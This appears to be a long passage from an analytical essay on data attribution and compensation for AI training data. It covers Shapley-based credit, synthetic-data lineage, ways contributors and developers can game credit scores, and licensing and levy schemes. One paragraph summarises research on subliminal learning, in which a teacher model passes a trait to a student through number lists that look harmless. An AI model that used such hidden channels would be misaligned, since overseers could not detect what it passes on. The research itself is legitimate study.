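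Passing credit back gives Ann a share without this retraining. If the lessons have a direct value of 60 and *a* is 1/2, then 30 goes to the first model's contributors. That 30 should be divided according to their influence on the lessons, not their value to the first model, since a poet might have improved that model considerably and still have no claim on its chemistry lessons. If Ann accounts for 1% of the influence, she gets 0.3. The developer would need reliable attribution scores from the first model, and any errors in them would carry over into payments for the second model.

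#### Whether the first contributors have a claim

When a model is trained on another model's output, the people whose work trained the first model arguably still have a claim, because the second model's abilities came partly from their work. If passing work through a model ended that claim, a developer could avoid paying writers by training on a model's paraphrases of their texts. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) argue that data creators lose economic value at each step from data to model weights to synthetic outputs. Only six of the 73 public data deals they examined mentioned sharing revenue with creators. This is evidence that creators rarely get a continuing share, although it doesn't establish what share they deserve.

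One argument against crediting the first model's contributors for its synthetic text is that people who learn from books and write their own don't owe the earlier authors a share of every sale. Contributors who agreed to a price for the first model may also have been paid already for its likely uses. Much of the synthetic text's value may also come from someone else's work. If the first model writes a thousand solutions and a program keeps the 50 that pass a test, the person who designed the test has a good claim to some of the credit.

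The claim seems strongest when synthetic text replaces particular works that a developer would otherwise have had to license. It is weaker when the text contains only common knowledge, or when most of the text's usefulness comes from an independent check. A single value of *a* can't distinguish these cases. It also makes the writers' share depend on how many models come between them and the final product. In the three-step chain, Dana can stand for the original writers, and Fay and Eli for developers whose models write training text. The writers then get 22.5, and one more model in between would cut that to 11.25.

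An experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows how far crediting rules can differ even when the data's lineage is known. In 100 simulated markets, they started with original data and added two sets of generated examples. The first set contained examples of a rare class. The second, made from the original data and the first set, contained examples that were hard to classify. Each set improved the model on average. The ordinary Shapley value credited the first generated set with almost nothing, and credited the original data and the second generated set with more than they had added.

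Asymmetric Data Shapley credited each data set with exactly the improvement it added. This rewards useful generation, but it gave the original contributors no share of what the generated data added. Anyone who thinks those contributors have a claim on that improvement needs a different rule, such as the author counterfactual or passing credit back.

#### Influence without visible traces

Synthetic text can carry influence that nobody could detect by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that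 the lists carried patterns specific to the weights the two models shared rather than a hidden message about owls.

A follow-up by Schrodi and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly removed the effect, as did small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts.

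Searching synthetic text for people's words, facts or style can therefore miss some of what a student model learns from it. To assign credit, a developer would need a record of which model wrote the text and what that model had trained on. But the researchers chose the preference that was passed on in these experiments. The experiments don't show that one writer's knowledge is passed on this way, or that it would help the student if it were.

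Jia, Oala and colleagues propose attaching lineage records to every dataset, model and intermediate result. They acknowledge that the records would have to represent combinations of data from perhaps millions of people, and that developers may not want to reveal how they filter and train. Such a record could show that Ann's text was in the first model's training set, but the size of her influence would still be an estimate.

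### Valuing data at the checkpoint it enters

When developers train a model in stages, Asymmetric Data Shapley values each stage's data by how much it improves on the checkpoint, the model weights saved before that stage began. A developer can then compare subsets of the current stage's data without repeating the earlier stages. This works only if the checkpoint contains everything about the earlier stages that affects the current one. For example, if the current stage also removes new examples that duplicate the original data, the developer needs that data as well as the weights.

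The method also gives later contributors all the credit for gains that earlier training made possible. Suppose general web text raises a model's score on a test of helpful answers from 0 to 20, and 1,000 example replies then raise it to 90. The method values each group's data at its own checkpoint, so the web writers get 20 and the reply writers get 70. But the replies would have taught an untrained model almost nothing. If they are worth 0 without the web text, the ordinary Shapley value splits the 70 equally, which gives the web writers 55 and the reply writers 35.

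A model's history of checkpoints also doesn't capture distillation. A student model can start from random weights and learn entirely from a teacher's text, so the teacher's training never appears in the student's checkpoints. If the developer had kept training the teacher, the writers whose work trained it would have kept their credit for the earlier stages. With a new student, those writers get nothing unless somebody records where the teacher's text came from and decides that they should get part of the credit for it.

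## How contributors and developers can game credit scores

The rules so far treat the contributors, their files and the model as fixed. Once scores decide payments, contributors can earn more by changing how they submit their data, and developers can pay less by changing how they train, even if neither change improves the model.

### Splitting one contributor into several

In a false-name attack, a contributor raises their total payment by submitting data under several identities. For example, if Dana's questions and Eli's answers are worth 40 points together and nothing apart, the Shapley value gives each person 20. Dana then submits half of her questions under a second name. If the model needs all three files before it learns anything, the files are interchangeable, so each name gets 13.3 points. Dana collects 26.7, and her share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant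 Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain these attacks.

With *k* names, Dana's share is *k*/(*k* + 1), so nine names would get her 36 of the 40 points. Eli could restore the even division by also splitting his answers among nine names, but the developer would then have to value 18 contributors instead of two. Splitting increases a person's payment by a larger factor in larger groups. If a model needs the data of all *n* people, using *k* names multiplies a person's payment by *nk*/(*n* + *k* − 1), so with 100 people a second name nearly doubles it.

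Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every reported identity its exact Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by splitting. The theorem covers all finite games in which extra data never lowers the score, and holds even if the only possible scores are 0 and 1. The example above proves it, because a rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay Dana half before she splits and two-thirds afterwards. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues had already shown in *Coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (2005) that the Shapley value and the core are vulnerable to false names in settings such as the internet. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues proposed a modified Shapley value as a repair in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (2008).

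Splitting a file doesn't always increase a contributor's credit. Dividing it changes nothing if each part adds the same amount to every coalition, and the theorem doesn't apply when the developer knows which names belong to the same person. But in the example, as with copying, any rule that treats interchangeable files equally and distributes the full amount rewards Dana for the extra name, not just the Shapley value.

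The Banzhaf value gives up full payout. The table shows what Dana and Eli receive in total as she adds names.

| Names Dana uses | Shapley: Dana, Eli | Banzhaf: Dana, Eli | Banzhaf rescaled to 40: Dana, Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 2 | 26.7, 13.3 | 20, 10 | 26.7, 13.3 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 15, 5 | 30, 10 |

Under the Banzhaf value, Dana gains nothing by adding a second name. Han and colleagues connect this to one of the value's axioms, that two players who merge into one keep the same combined value. Adding a third name reduces her total payment. But the second name also halves Eli's payment, so she could use it to hurt a competitor without lowering her own payment. If the developer scales the payments back up to 40, Dana gains as much from splitting as she does under the Shapley value.

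### Valuing clusters of similar content

Burnat and Davidson's repair is to calculate values for distinct pieces of content instead of for accounts. They call the result a quotient semivalue:

1. Compare the submitted items, such as documents, and link those that appear to be versions of the same thing. The evidence can be matching text, a similarity score or a record of a shared source.
2. Treat each set of linked items as a cluster and replace it with a standard version, so that ten copies don't count ten times in training.
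3. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the clusters as players.
4. Divide each cluster's value among the accounts that submitted its items.

Under this method, a contributor gains nothing by using extra accounts if the clusters and their standard versions stay the same and step 4 gives each person the same total however many accounts they use.

The second condition is hard to meet. In the running example, Ann's text and Cat's reposts form one cluster, and Ben's file forms another if the developer doesn't mistake it for a copy. Ann and Cat's cluster then gets 30 points and Ben's gets 60, as after deduplication, no matter how often Cat reposts. But if step 4 splits a cluster's points equally among accounts and Cat posts one copy from each of eight accounts, she gets 26.7 of the 30 points and Ann gets 3.3. Clustering protects people outside the cluster, such as Ben, but Ann's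 share still depends on whether the developer knows who wrote the text or who owns the accounts.

Burnat and Davidson tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight contributors, each holding 60 examples. They grouped whole accounts that had matching items to keep the number of players small. In the table, 1 means an attack left the attacker's total payment unchanged, and 2 means the attack doubled it.

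| Payment rule | Different examples divided among three accounts | Copies spread over extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of each account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf value of each account | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of each cluster, by similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of each cluster, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

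Clustering by similarity cut the gain from copying from 1.74 to 0.96, as low as if the developer had known who owned every account. It didn't help with clean splits, in which the accounts share no content. If Dana puts her odd-numbered questions in one account and her even-numbered ones in another, the two files may be no more alike than two strangers' files. A better similarity measure wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show that one person owns both accounts.

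#### False merges and missed matches

Burnat and Davidson started with perfect clustering, then added missed matches, which let a copy count as new content, and false merges, which treat independent work as a copy. Removing each correct link with a 40% probability raised the attacker's gain only from 0.96 to 1.13. Adding false links between different contributors' data with the same probability raised it to 2.46, more than the 1.71 the attacker got with no clustering.

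When a developer wrongly groups different people's work as copies, attackers can benefit if the accounts in the group share its value equally. If Dana's and Eli's guides are mistaken for copies, each gets half of the value, but Dana can get two-thirds by adding a second account. Dividing the value according to the number of distinct items each account supplied works better. In a simulation with a 20% rate of false links, this lowered the attacker's gain from 1.80 to 1.38. Honest contributors can still lose money when their work is grouped with someone else's. The simulated errors were random, whereas real ones would probably fall mostly on people who write about the same subjects.

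The right similarity threshold varied between collections. On news articles, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 removed the gain, but 0.95 missed so many near-copies that the gain was still 1.78. On film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 worked. A threshold of 0.50 merged so much unrelated text that the attacker did slightly better than with no defence (2.02 compared with 1.90).

Burnat and Davidson propose a way to choose the threshold in advance, and it predicted the safe range on a new image collection. But the attacker gained nothing on that collection under ordinary Shapley values, so the test shows only that the prediction avoids harmful merges. For these tests, they made near-copies by adding slight random noise to the items' numerical representations, and a language model's paraphrase could look much less like its source.

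### Shell companies

Large owners can gain credit by splitting their collections among subsidiaries, which Lee and colleagues call a shell company attack. The attack exploits the rule that treats each group's whole collection as one player, and it doesn't require the split parts to depend on one another. Suppose Dana and Eli own two equally good articles each, and a model scores 40 with any one article, 60 with two, 70 with three and 75 with all four. If each owner counts as one player, each gets 37.5 in credit. If Dana moves one article to a subsidiary, her two companies get 40 in total and Eli gets 35.

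Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average when the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. In the example, successive articles add 40, 20, 10 and 5. If *U*(*s*) is the average score with *s* items drawn from the same population, the condition is

*U*(*s* + 3) − 3*U*(*s* + 2) + 3*U*(*s* + 1) − *U*(*s*) > 0

The proposed remedy, Faithful Group Shapley, credits each group with the sum of its items' individual Shapley values. Each of the four articles is worth 18.75, so Dana gets 37.5 whether she uses one company or two. It is the only rule that satisfies group versions of Shapley's four axioms and a fifth, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how other people group their data.

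One experiment compared two credit rules, one that treats groups as players and Faithful Group Shapley, on the image generator Stable Diffusion after further training on 30 logo images from each of four brands. When Google's and Sprite's images were each split into groups of 20 and 10, the first rule gave each of those brands more credit than Vodafone for generated images of Vodafone's logo. Under Faithful Group Shapley, the brands' shares stayed stable.

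Summing also makes clean splits between accounts harmless, since moving an article to another account doesn't change the article's value. But this only works if the definition of an item is fixed. If Dana can cut her file of questions in two and have each part count as an item, she gets two-thirds of the credit again.

Copying is also still a problem, because each copy counts as an extra item. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but they describe protecting against both copying and shell companies as an open challenge. They note that even the Banzhaf value can reward someone who only copies other people's data. Burnat and Davidson suggest valuing clusters of similar content, then adding up the values of each owner's clusters. This would address both problems where the clustering is accurate and the developer can fairly divide the value of clusters that contain several owners'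 content.

### Overstated value in federated learning

In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, so a server needs their cooperation to score combinations of their data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, showed that participants can exploit this by using different data when they retrain the model for valuation. Suppose Dana and Eli each hold two sets of records. If a model trained on one of Dana's sets and both of Eli's scores poorly, her other set looks more valuable, so she has a reason to use bad data in that run. This doesn't harm the final model, because the participants have already trained it.

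In tests with three participants, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106% to 210%, depending on the type of federated learning. In one setting, it raised leave-one-out scores to more than 500 times their level without the attack.

Those Shapley values were sums over each participant's sets of data, and Faithful Group Shapley also calculates a group's value this way. The proposed remedy, Truth-Shapley, instead treats a participant's full dataset as one player. A higher score for any coalition that includes Dana then never lowers her payment, so she has no reason to spoil a run if she believes her honest data would produce the best score. But treating each participant as one player makes shell companies profitable, so the remedy also requires someone to check who the participants are.

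In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that one participant could inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't rule out manipulated scores. A developer that already holds everyone's files can assemble each combination of contributors' data itself, which protects it from spoiled runs when measuring contributions.

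### Rewards for recruiting others

The Shapley value can also discourage people from bringing in new contributors. If Dana has photographs worth 40 points and invites Eli, who has the same ones, her payment falls from 40 to 20. *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) addresses this with the layered Shapley value, which groups people by how many invitations separate them from the buyer and counts everyone in the nearer layers as having joined first. Eli then gets nothing for photographs that Dana has already supplied, and she loses nothing by inviting him. The calculation resembles Asymmetric Data Shapley, but it orders people by invitation, regardless of who made the data first.

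People also earn a bonus when someone they recruited, directly or through others, supplies new data. Total payments can't exceed the value of the data, but contributors can collect the bonus by recruiting themselves under a false name, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose the buyer pays contributors half of their layered value and pays a quarter of that value to whoever recruited them. If Dana submits her photographs herself, she gets 20. If she invites a second account of her own and submits them from there, that account gets 20 and her first account gets a bonus of 10. Her main risk is that someone nearer to the buyer submits the same photographs.

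### How developers can lower what they owe

Developers control how a model is trained, and under some payment schemes they pay less when credit moves away from outside authors. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ordinary further training could move that credit.

The researchers trained a small language model, with about 11 million weights, on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They treated five books as free for the developer to use and the other 15 as books whose authors it had to pay, and repeated the test with five different divisions of the books. They calculated payments at 1,000 points in the model's output using TRAK and LoGra, which estimate influence from gradients. At each point, the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores earned equal payments.

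The researchers then trained the model further with methods that developers already use to adjust finished models. They didn't alter the books, interfere with the scoring or use any scores as feedback. The training could still shift credit because the scores depend partly on how well the model has learned each text.

| Further training | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Accuracy on authors' books |
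|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% |
| Mildest | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) | 60.5% |
| Intermediate | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) | 58.0% |
| Strongest | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) | 48.4% |

Accuracy here means how often the model correctly predicted the next character in passages it hadn't trained on. Some authors lost much more than the average. Under TRAK, the strongest training cut one author's payment by 88.6%.

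Keating and colleagues argue that the developer keeps the value of the authors' work while paying less for it. Their evidence is that another AI model correctly identified the book each output resembled 79% to 82% of the time after the further training, up from 67%. But a passage can sound like *Moby-Dick* and still be poor text, and accuracy on the authors' books fell in every version. Few commercial developers would accept a fall from 68% to 48% to save on royalties. They would probably find the mildest version more tolerable, but even that reduced accuracy by nearly eight percentage points.

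The study shows that an independent party can apply an attribution method correctly and still get scores that the developer's training has shifted. It doesn't show how large the shift would be, or how much accuracy the developer would lose, in a commercial model, which has thousands of times as many weights and far more varied data. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They didn't test Shapley values, including In-Run Data Shapley. Large developers might not need a deliberate attack, though. If they produce several versions of a model that perform equally well, they could release the one for which they owe authors the least.

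The developer had an incentive to shift credit to the five free books partly because, under the payment rule, it paid nothing for credit they received. If it had owed the outside authors a fixed total, shifting credit to the free books wouldn't have saved it any money, though it could still have favoured some authors over others.

### Defences

Checking contributors' identities is the most direct defence against false names. If the developer checks the legal identity of everyone it pays, Dana can't be paid under two names. She could still ask a friend to submit some of her data, and companies could still register subsidiaries. Burnat and Davidson show that any fixed cost per identity eventually makes further splitting unprofitable. In the questions and answers example, Dana's second name earns her 6.7 more points, her third 3.3 and her fourth 2, so if each extra name costs her 3 points, she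 stops at three names. Identity checks would exclude people who want to stay anonymous, as many do on forums and wikis.

Trusted lineage can show that Cat copied Ann, which similarity alone can't. But once lineage affects payment, people have a reason to falsify it. Cat could backdate her page to make Ann look like the copier. Burnat and Davidson point out that Priority-Aware Shapley doesn't check the lineage people report. If the lineage is reliable, they suggest forming clusters first and then applying precedence between them. Recording each item's source doesn't stop clean splits like Dana's, because her odd-numbered and even-numbered questions are different items. The record would also have to identify their common owner.

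Audits can establish whether a developer calculated the scores as it said it did. *ZK-Value* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof of a data valuation, which any third party can check without seeing the private data. But the developer in Keating and colleagues' test would have passed such an audit, because the books, scoring method and model were all genuine. An auditor would also have to examine the training itself, perhaps by scoring saved versions of the model before and after each stage and asking about large shifts in credit. Proving intent would be difficult, because the same training methods have legitimate uses.

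Payments that don't depend on the score remove the developer's reason to manipulate it. In the same test, equal payment per book would have given the authors 75 cents of each dollar, slightly more than the 72 cents they got under the original scores, and further training could not have changed their share. But equal payment, as in the Anthropic settlement, ignores how much the model learned from each book. Contributors can also exploit a flat rate by submitting more of whatever it pays for, as the gains from equal pay per account and per example show. Flat rates are therefore safer for books with registered copyrights than for forum posts or web pages, which anyone can produce in large numbers.

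## Turning credit into payment

Even an accurate credit score determines only each contributor's share. If Ann's share is 2%, somebody still has to decide what she gets 2% of, how much the developer keeps first, and whether to pay her once or every time someone uses the model. These decisions can affect her income more than the choice of attribution method does.

### The pool and the developer's part

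*Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), a study for the French culture ministry, breaks the calculation into three steps already used for copyright payments. The steps are to work out how much income depends on the creative works, set the fraction of it that goes to creators, and divide that fraction among them. Shapley values and similar scores help mainly with the last step.

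The income shared with creators could be revenue or profit. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a model and spends $95 million on computing and staff. Creators would receive $10 million from a 10 percent share of revenue, which is twice the company's profit. If they were paid 10 percent of profit instead, they would receive $500,000, and nothing in a year when the company lost money. Revenue is also harder to shrink by moving costs between accounts.

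Farchy and Blain would base payment only on revenue with a real link to the works, just as authors get no share of what a cinema earns from sweets. They would collect it from companies that sell AI services, including those that build applications on someone else's model. A company that offered its service for free could not claim that there was nothing to share.

Deciding how much the developer keeps is harder. The developer can be treated as a player in the game, but its share then depends on how the writers are counted. Suppose there are one developer and 99 writers. If the model needs all 99 texts, all 100 players are equally necessary and the developer's Shapley value is 1% of the total. If the texts all contain the same material and any one is enough, the developer gets 99%. If the writers bargain as a single player, each side gets half in both cases.

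In practice, bargaining determines how revenue is split. French authors receive about 10% of bookshop revenue on average, and Spotify keeps about 30% of its revenue. Farchy and Blain found no clear economic rule behind such rates.

A Swiss consultancy tried to calculate a rate by estimating what Google owed the country's press for using its articles in search results. It started with 1 billion francs of search revenue and attributed 55% of it to searches for information. An experiment suggested that 70% of people would not have used the search engine for these searches without press content, which left 385 million francs. The consultancy assigned publishers 40% of that, or 154 million francs.

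The 70% figure comes from removing all the press content at once, which avoids the near-zero values from removing one newspaper at a time. But the 40% is a judgement about what makes a fair bargain, and using 20% instead would halve the bill. Farchy and Blain call the figures contestable and don't think they apply to other markets.

One proposal sets three levels of payment according to what an AI system is for. The rate would be lowest for general models, higher for specialised cultural tools that don't compete with creators, such as one that identifies songs, and highest for tools whose output could replace human work. French music licensing already bases rates on use, so a hairdresser who plays background music pays a much smaller percentage of revenue than a nightclub.

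Farchy and Blain considered charging by stage of training instead, because a relevant text matters more in fine-tuning than among billions of web pages. They rejected the idea because a developer could buy texts at the cheap rate for early training and then quietly reuse them for fine-tuning. The purpose of a finished product is easier to see. But a general chatbot can also write stories and translate novels, so the lowest rate might apply to some of the systems that compete most with writers.

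### Royalties based on output likelihood

A developer can pay contributors once for training on their data, or pay them a royalty on each output. A single payment is simple and certain, but both sides have to guess what the model will earn. Royalties rise and fall with the model's success, but somebody has to work out whose data was responsible for each output.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose a way to do this with Shapley values. When a user accepts an output, they ask how likely other versions of the model, trained on fewer owners' data, would have been to produce it. A coalition's utility is

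*v*(*S*) = log [probability of the output with the data of *S* / probability with only public-domain data]

With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the probability is worth one bit. Suppose Dana and Eli own the only copyrighted data.

| Copyrighted data in training | Likelihood of the output, relative to public-domain data alone | Utility in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Dana's | 8 times | 3 |
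| Eli's | 4 times | 2 |
| Both | 16 times | 4 |

Dana adds 3 bits if she joins first and 2 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 2.5. Eli's is 1.5. Their royalty shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. If the user paid $1 and the developer kept 40 cents, Dana would get 37.5 cents and Eli 22.5.

The method's main attraction is that it measures what users wanted from the model instead of a test score. It also ranked data sensibly in experiments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 410 million weights on different combinations of five text collections, then scored a medical abstract. A collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and full medical papers also scored well. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one.

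But the shares always add up to 100%, however little the owners contributed. If every utility in the table were a hundredth as large, Dana and Eli would still divide the whole 60 cents. Wang and colleagues found that when an image was unrelated to any of four copyright owners, they got almost equal shares. The researchers regard this as a safeguard against favouring anyone, but it would mean paying all four for a picture none of them had influenced. A developer could instead make the pool grow with the number of bits, and would then need to choose a price per bit.

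The scheme also replaces negative values with zero. If Fay's data makes one output less likely by a bit and another more likely by a bit, she earns a royalty on the second and loses nothing on the first. Most people would probably accept this, since few contributors would sign up for a scheme that could leave them owing money.

Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, because it requires a model for each combination of owners. They suggest scoring a small sample of outputs and scaling up the results. That reduces the number of outputs to score, but doesn't make it easier to measure one writer's contribution among millions.

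Some companies already sell per-output attribution. *Dream machine* (2026) describes Musical AI, a start-up that raised $4.5 million in January 2026 to calculate each input's contribution to generated music and license it accordingly. Such calculations may be inaccurate. Farchy and Blain cite a test on a fairly small music dataset in which the results of a fast gradient method had a correlation of only about 30% with those of retraining. They conclude that attribution methods can't yet work for general models but might help to divide money among the works used by a specialised one.

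### Prices for new data

Annotators, who label or write training examples for a developer, are in a stronger position than people whose text is already online because they can stop working. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, argue that low pay drives away the best annotators, and that the resulting loss of quality eventually hurts buyers. They propose linking each price to how much the data improves the model.

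Suppose Dana's worked medical answers cost her $20 of time and are worth $60 to a developer, while Eli's cost him $4 and are worth $10. At a flat price of $8, only Eli sells, and the developer gains $2. If the developer instead pays half of each set's value, Dana gets $30 and Eli $5, both sell, and the developer gains $35. In experiments on mathematics, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning, Zhang and colleagues found that their pricing raised sellers' earnings and gave buyers more performance per dollar.

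This is a good argument for paying for future work, because it appeals to the developer's own interests. It is weaker for web pages that a developer copied years ago. The developer also has to know what data is worth before buying it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) points out that a buyer can't judge data without examining it, and that anyone who examines it can copy it.

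### Equal payments and contributor funds

Paying the same amount for every work avoids having to value each one. The largest example is the Anthropic settlement, at about $3,000 per book, but that payment wasn't for training. According to Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, the judge ruled that training on the books and scanning books the company had bought were both fair use, a legal exception to copyright. Anthropic's legal risk came from the pirated copies it kept. Under the same ruling, a company that had bought every book would have owed the authors nothing more.

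A voluntary deal by the publisher HarperCollins is a better guide to a market price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the publisher licensed books for $5,000 each and split the money equally with authors, so an author got $2,500 per book, compared with about $1,500 under the settlement's default split.

Equal payment is cheap to run and easy to check, and image libraries use a similar rule for their contributor funds. Shutterstock licenses its whole collection to AI developers and pays photographers in proportion to the number of images each has in the dataset. Farchy and Blain cite an estimate, based on 58 contributors, that payments averaged $0.0078 per image, or $46 per portfolio, every six months. At that rate, payments for 615 million images would total about $4.8 million.

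Quartz, a business news site, reports that Shutterstock's AI licensing brought in $104 million in 2023. Two payments at the estimated rate would give contributors about 9% of that. The sample is small, so the true figure could be quite different, but most of the money seems to have stayed with the company. This rule also pays a photographer with ten nearly identical pictures ten times as much as someone with one remarkable picture.

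### Collective licences and levies

Under a collective licence, many owners authorise one organisation to sell access to their works, collect the fee and divide it. A levy is a charge set by law, so developers don't need to negotiate. Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose a levy on AI providers for works they use without a licence, with a way for owners to opt out. The main argument for both is that owners should not go unpaid just because a developer can't negotiate with millions of them separately.

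Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, finds the idea attractive but doubts that it can work. A licence for web text would need permission from nearly everyone who has posted online. Ownership is often unclear because publishers and authors can both claim the right to license training. Few organisations outside music could distribute the money. She also argues that established companies might welcome a compulsory fee because it would keep out smaller competitors. Nobody knows, she adds, how much value each input adds to a general model. She expects the system to cost more to run than it would pay out.

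*At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarises her fuller assessment from July 2026, which covers collective licences and levies and again emphasises prohibitive transaction costs. Large publishers may negotiate licences themselves, but individual authors face costs that make collective licensing infeasible without some intervention.

She describes another danger in the transcript of Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). A 1992 American law taxed digital audio tape machines and blank tapes to compensate copyright owners for home copying. The computer industry got hard drives excluded, and people were soon copying music in ways the levy didn't cover. An AI levy on training runs could fail similarly if developers trained abroad or bought synthetic text from another company. A charge on sales to customers would be harder to avoid.

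These objections are strongest against a scheme that tries to pay everyone exactly what they contributed. Collecting societies have long divided money by rough estimates. In France, devices in 120 nightclubs record which songs are played, and a society divides the fees from all nightclubs accordingly. This is harder to do for AI because nobody can observe when a model uses a particular essay it learned from.

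A study published by the European Parliament (2025) favours a compulsory licence with a royalty rate set by a public authority. In its economic model, this usually produced higher overall welfare than the alternatives. Voluntary licensing risked high costs and too little training data. The study also found that users would bear most of the cost of royalties, so royalties wouldn't simply move money from AI companies to writers.

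Voluntary collective licences exist but remain rare in the European Union, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, which lists one for music from the Swedish society STIM and others from licensing bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the European Parliament's rapporteur, the member responsible for its report on the subject, for a fee of 5% to 7% of companies' global turnover. Parliament itself opposes selling a global training licence for a flat fee. The same paper warns that authors who have transferred their rights to a publisher or studio may receive nothing extra from a licence.

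### Who gets paid now

Most of the money currently goes to companies that own or host large collections. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals and found that only seven compensated the original creators. Kazlauskas runs Vana, a company that pools people's personal data for sale, so she has an interest in the issue, but Jia and colleagues independently found revenue sharing in only six of 73 deals. They could find an actual amount for just one of the six, $2,500, while the deals without revenue sharing had disclosed payments of $677.3 million. Most contracts are secret, so some creators may receive money that neither survey counted.

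The exceptions mostly involve people who could bargain. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of the newspaper's AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure.

Reddit's users have no such agreement. Google pays the company about $60 million a year for their posts, and Reddit told investors in 2024 that its data licences were worth $203 million over two to three years. Jia and colleagues report that the users who wrote the posts received none of this money. Quartz reports that Reddit now wants to charge more as its posts become more useful to AI answers. This would tie Reddit's income, but not its users' income, to the value of the posts.

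Wikipedia's arrangement is different because its text is already free to reuse. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, instead charges companies such as Google for fast and reliable access through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The income supports the Foundation, and volunteer editors don't receive a share.

#### Dividing Reddit's fee

Reddit's users might not gain much from a share. If 100 million people wrote the posts that Google licenses, dividing the entire $60 million equally would give each of them 60 cents a year. With 10 million writers, each would get $6.

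Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that a British licensing body covers its costs by keeping a little over 5% of the money it handles. Five percent of 60 cents is 3 cents, which would have to cover finding the person behind a username, checking their bank details, dealing with tax and sending the money. If this cost $2 per person, paying 100 million people would cost $200 million, more than three times the fee.

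| Who shares the $60 million | People | Payment each | Total cost of paying them at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if there are 100 million writers | 100 million | $0.60 | $200 million |
| Everyone, if there are 10 million writers | 10 million | $6 | $20 million |
| The most active million, if they earn half of the credit | 1 million | $30 | $2 million |

The last row assumes that a small group wrote much of the valuable text, as on Wikipedia. Paying only that group is affordable, but the other 99 million people would be owed 30 cents each and would get nothing. Reddit could instead let small balances build up until they were worth sending, or spend the money on something its users chose together.

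Samuelson's prediction about costs is therefore right for a fee of this size, but a larger pool could change the result. A 5% levy on a company with a turnover of $20 billion would raise $1 billion, or $10 for each of 100 million people. Making those payments would still use up a fifth of the money. The same $1 billion would provide $2,000 per book for 500,000 books, so the result depends heavily on whether the levy is meant for published authors or for everyone who has written online.

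### Unpaid commons

Some contributors might not want the money. People who edit Wikipedia or answer questions on forums have usually agreed to let others reuse their work, and many contribute because they enjoy it or believe in the project. If a developer offered them 60 cents a year, they might start to see their work as a badly paid job.

An experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini supports this worry. They sent students out to collect charitable donations and offered some of them a percentage of the total. Unpaid students collected the most, those offered 10% collected less, and those offered 1% collected the least. But the students worked for an afternoon on an assigned task, while Wikipedia's editors choose their own work and often continue for years, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for the editors.

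Leaving volunteers unpaid can also discourage them if they think others are profiting. Christian Peukert and colleagues studied Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free, after it released a set of images for training AI. Photographers whose pictures were in the set left the site at a higher rate than others and uploaded fewer new pictures. The study doesn't show whether payment would have kept them.

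Paying the project instead of its members may avoid both problems. Wikimedia Enterprise already does this to some extent, and a levy could fund servers, software and legal help without paying contributors by the edit. Free collections also benefit people who never contribute to them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that these collections limit what private sellers can charge, because developers can use the free alternative instead.

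### Data as labour

The technologist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three colleagues made the broadest case for payment in a 2018 paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They argue that companies treat data as capital, a natural by-product that belongs to whoever collects it. If companies treated it as labour, the people who produce it would expect wages and could bargain over them.

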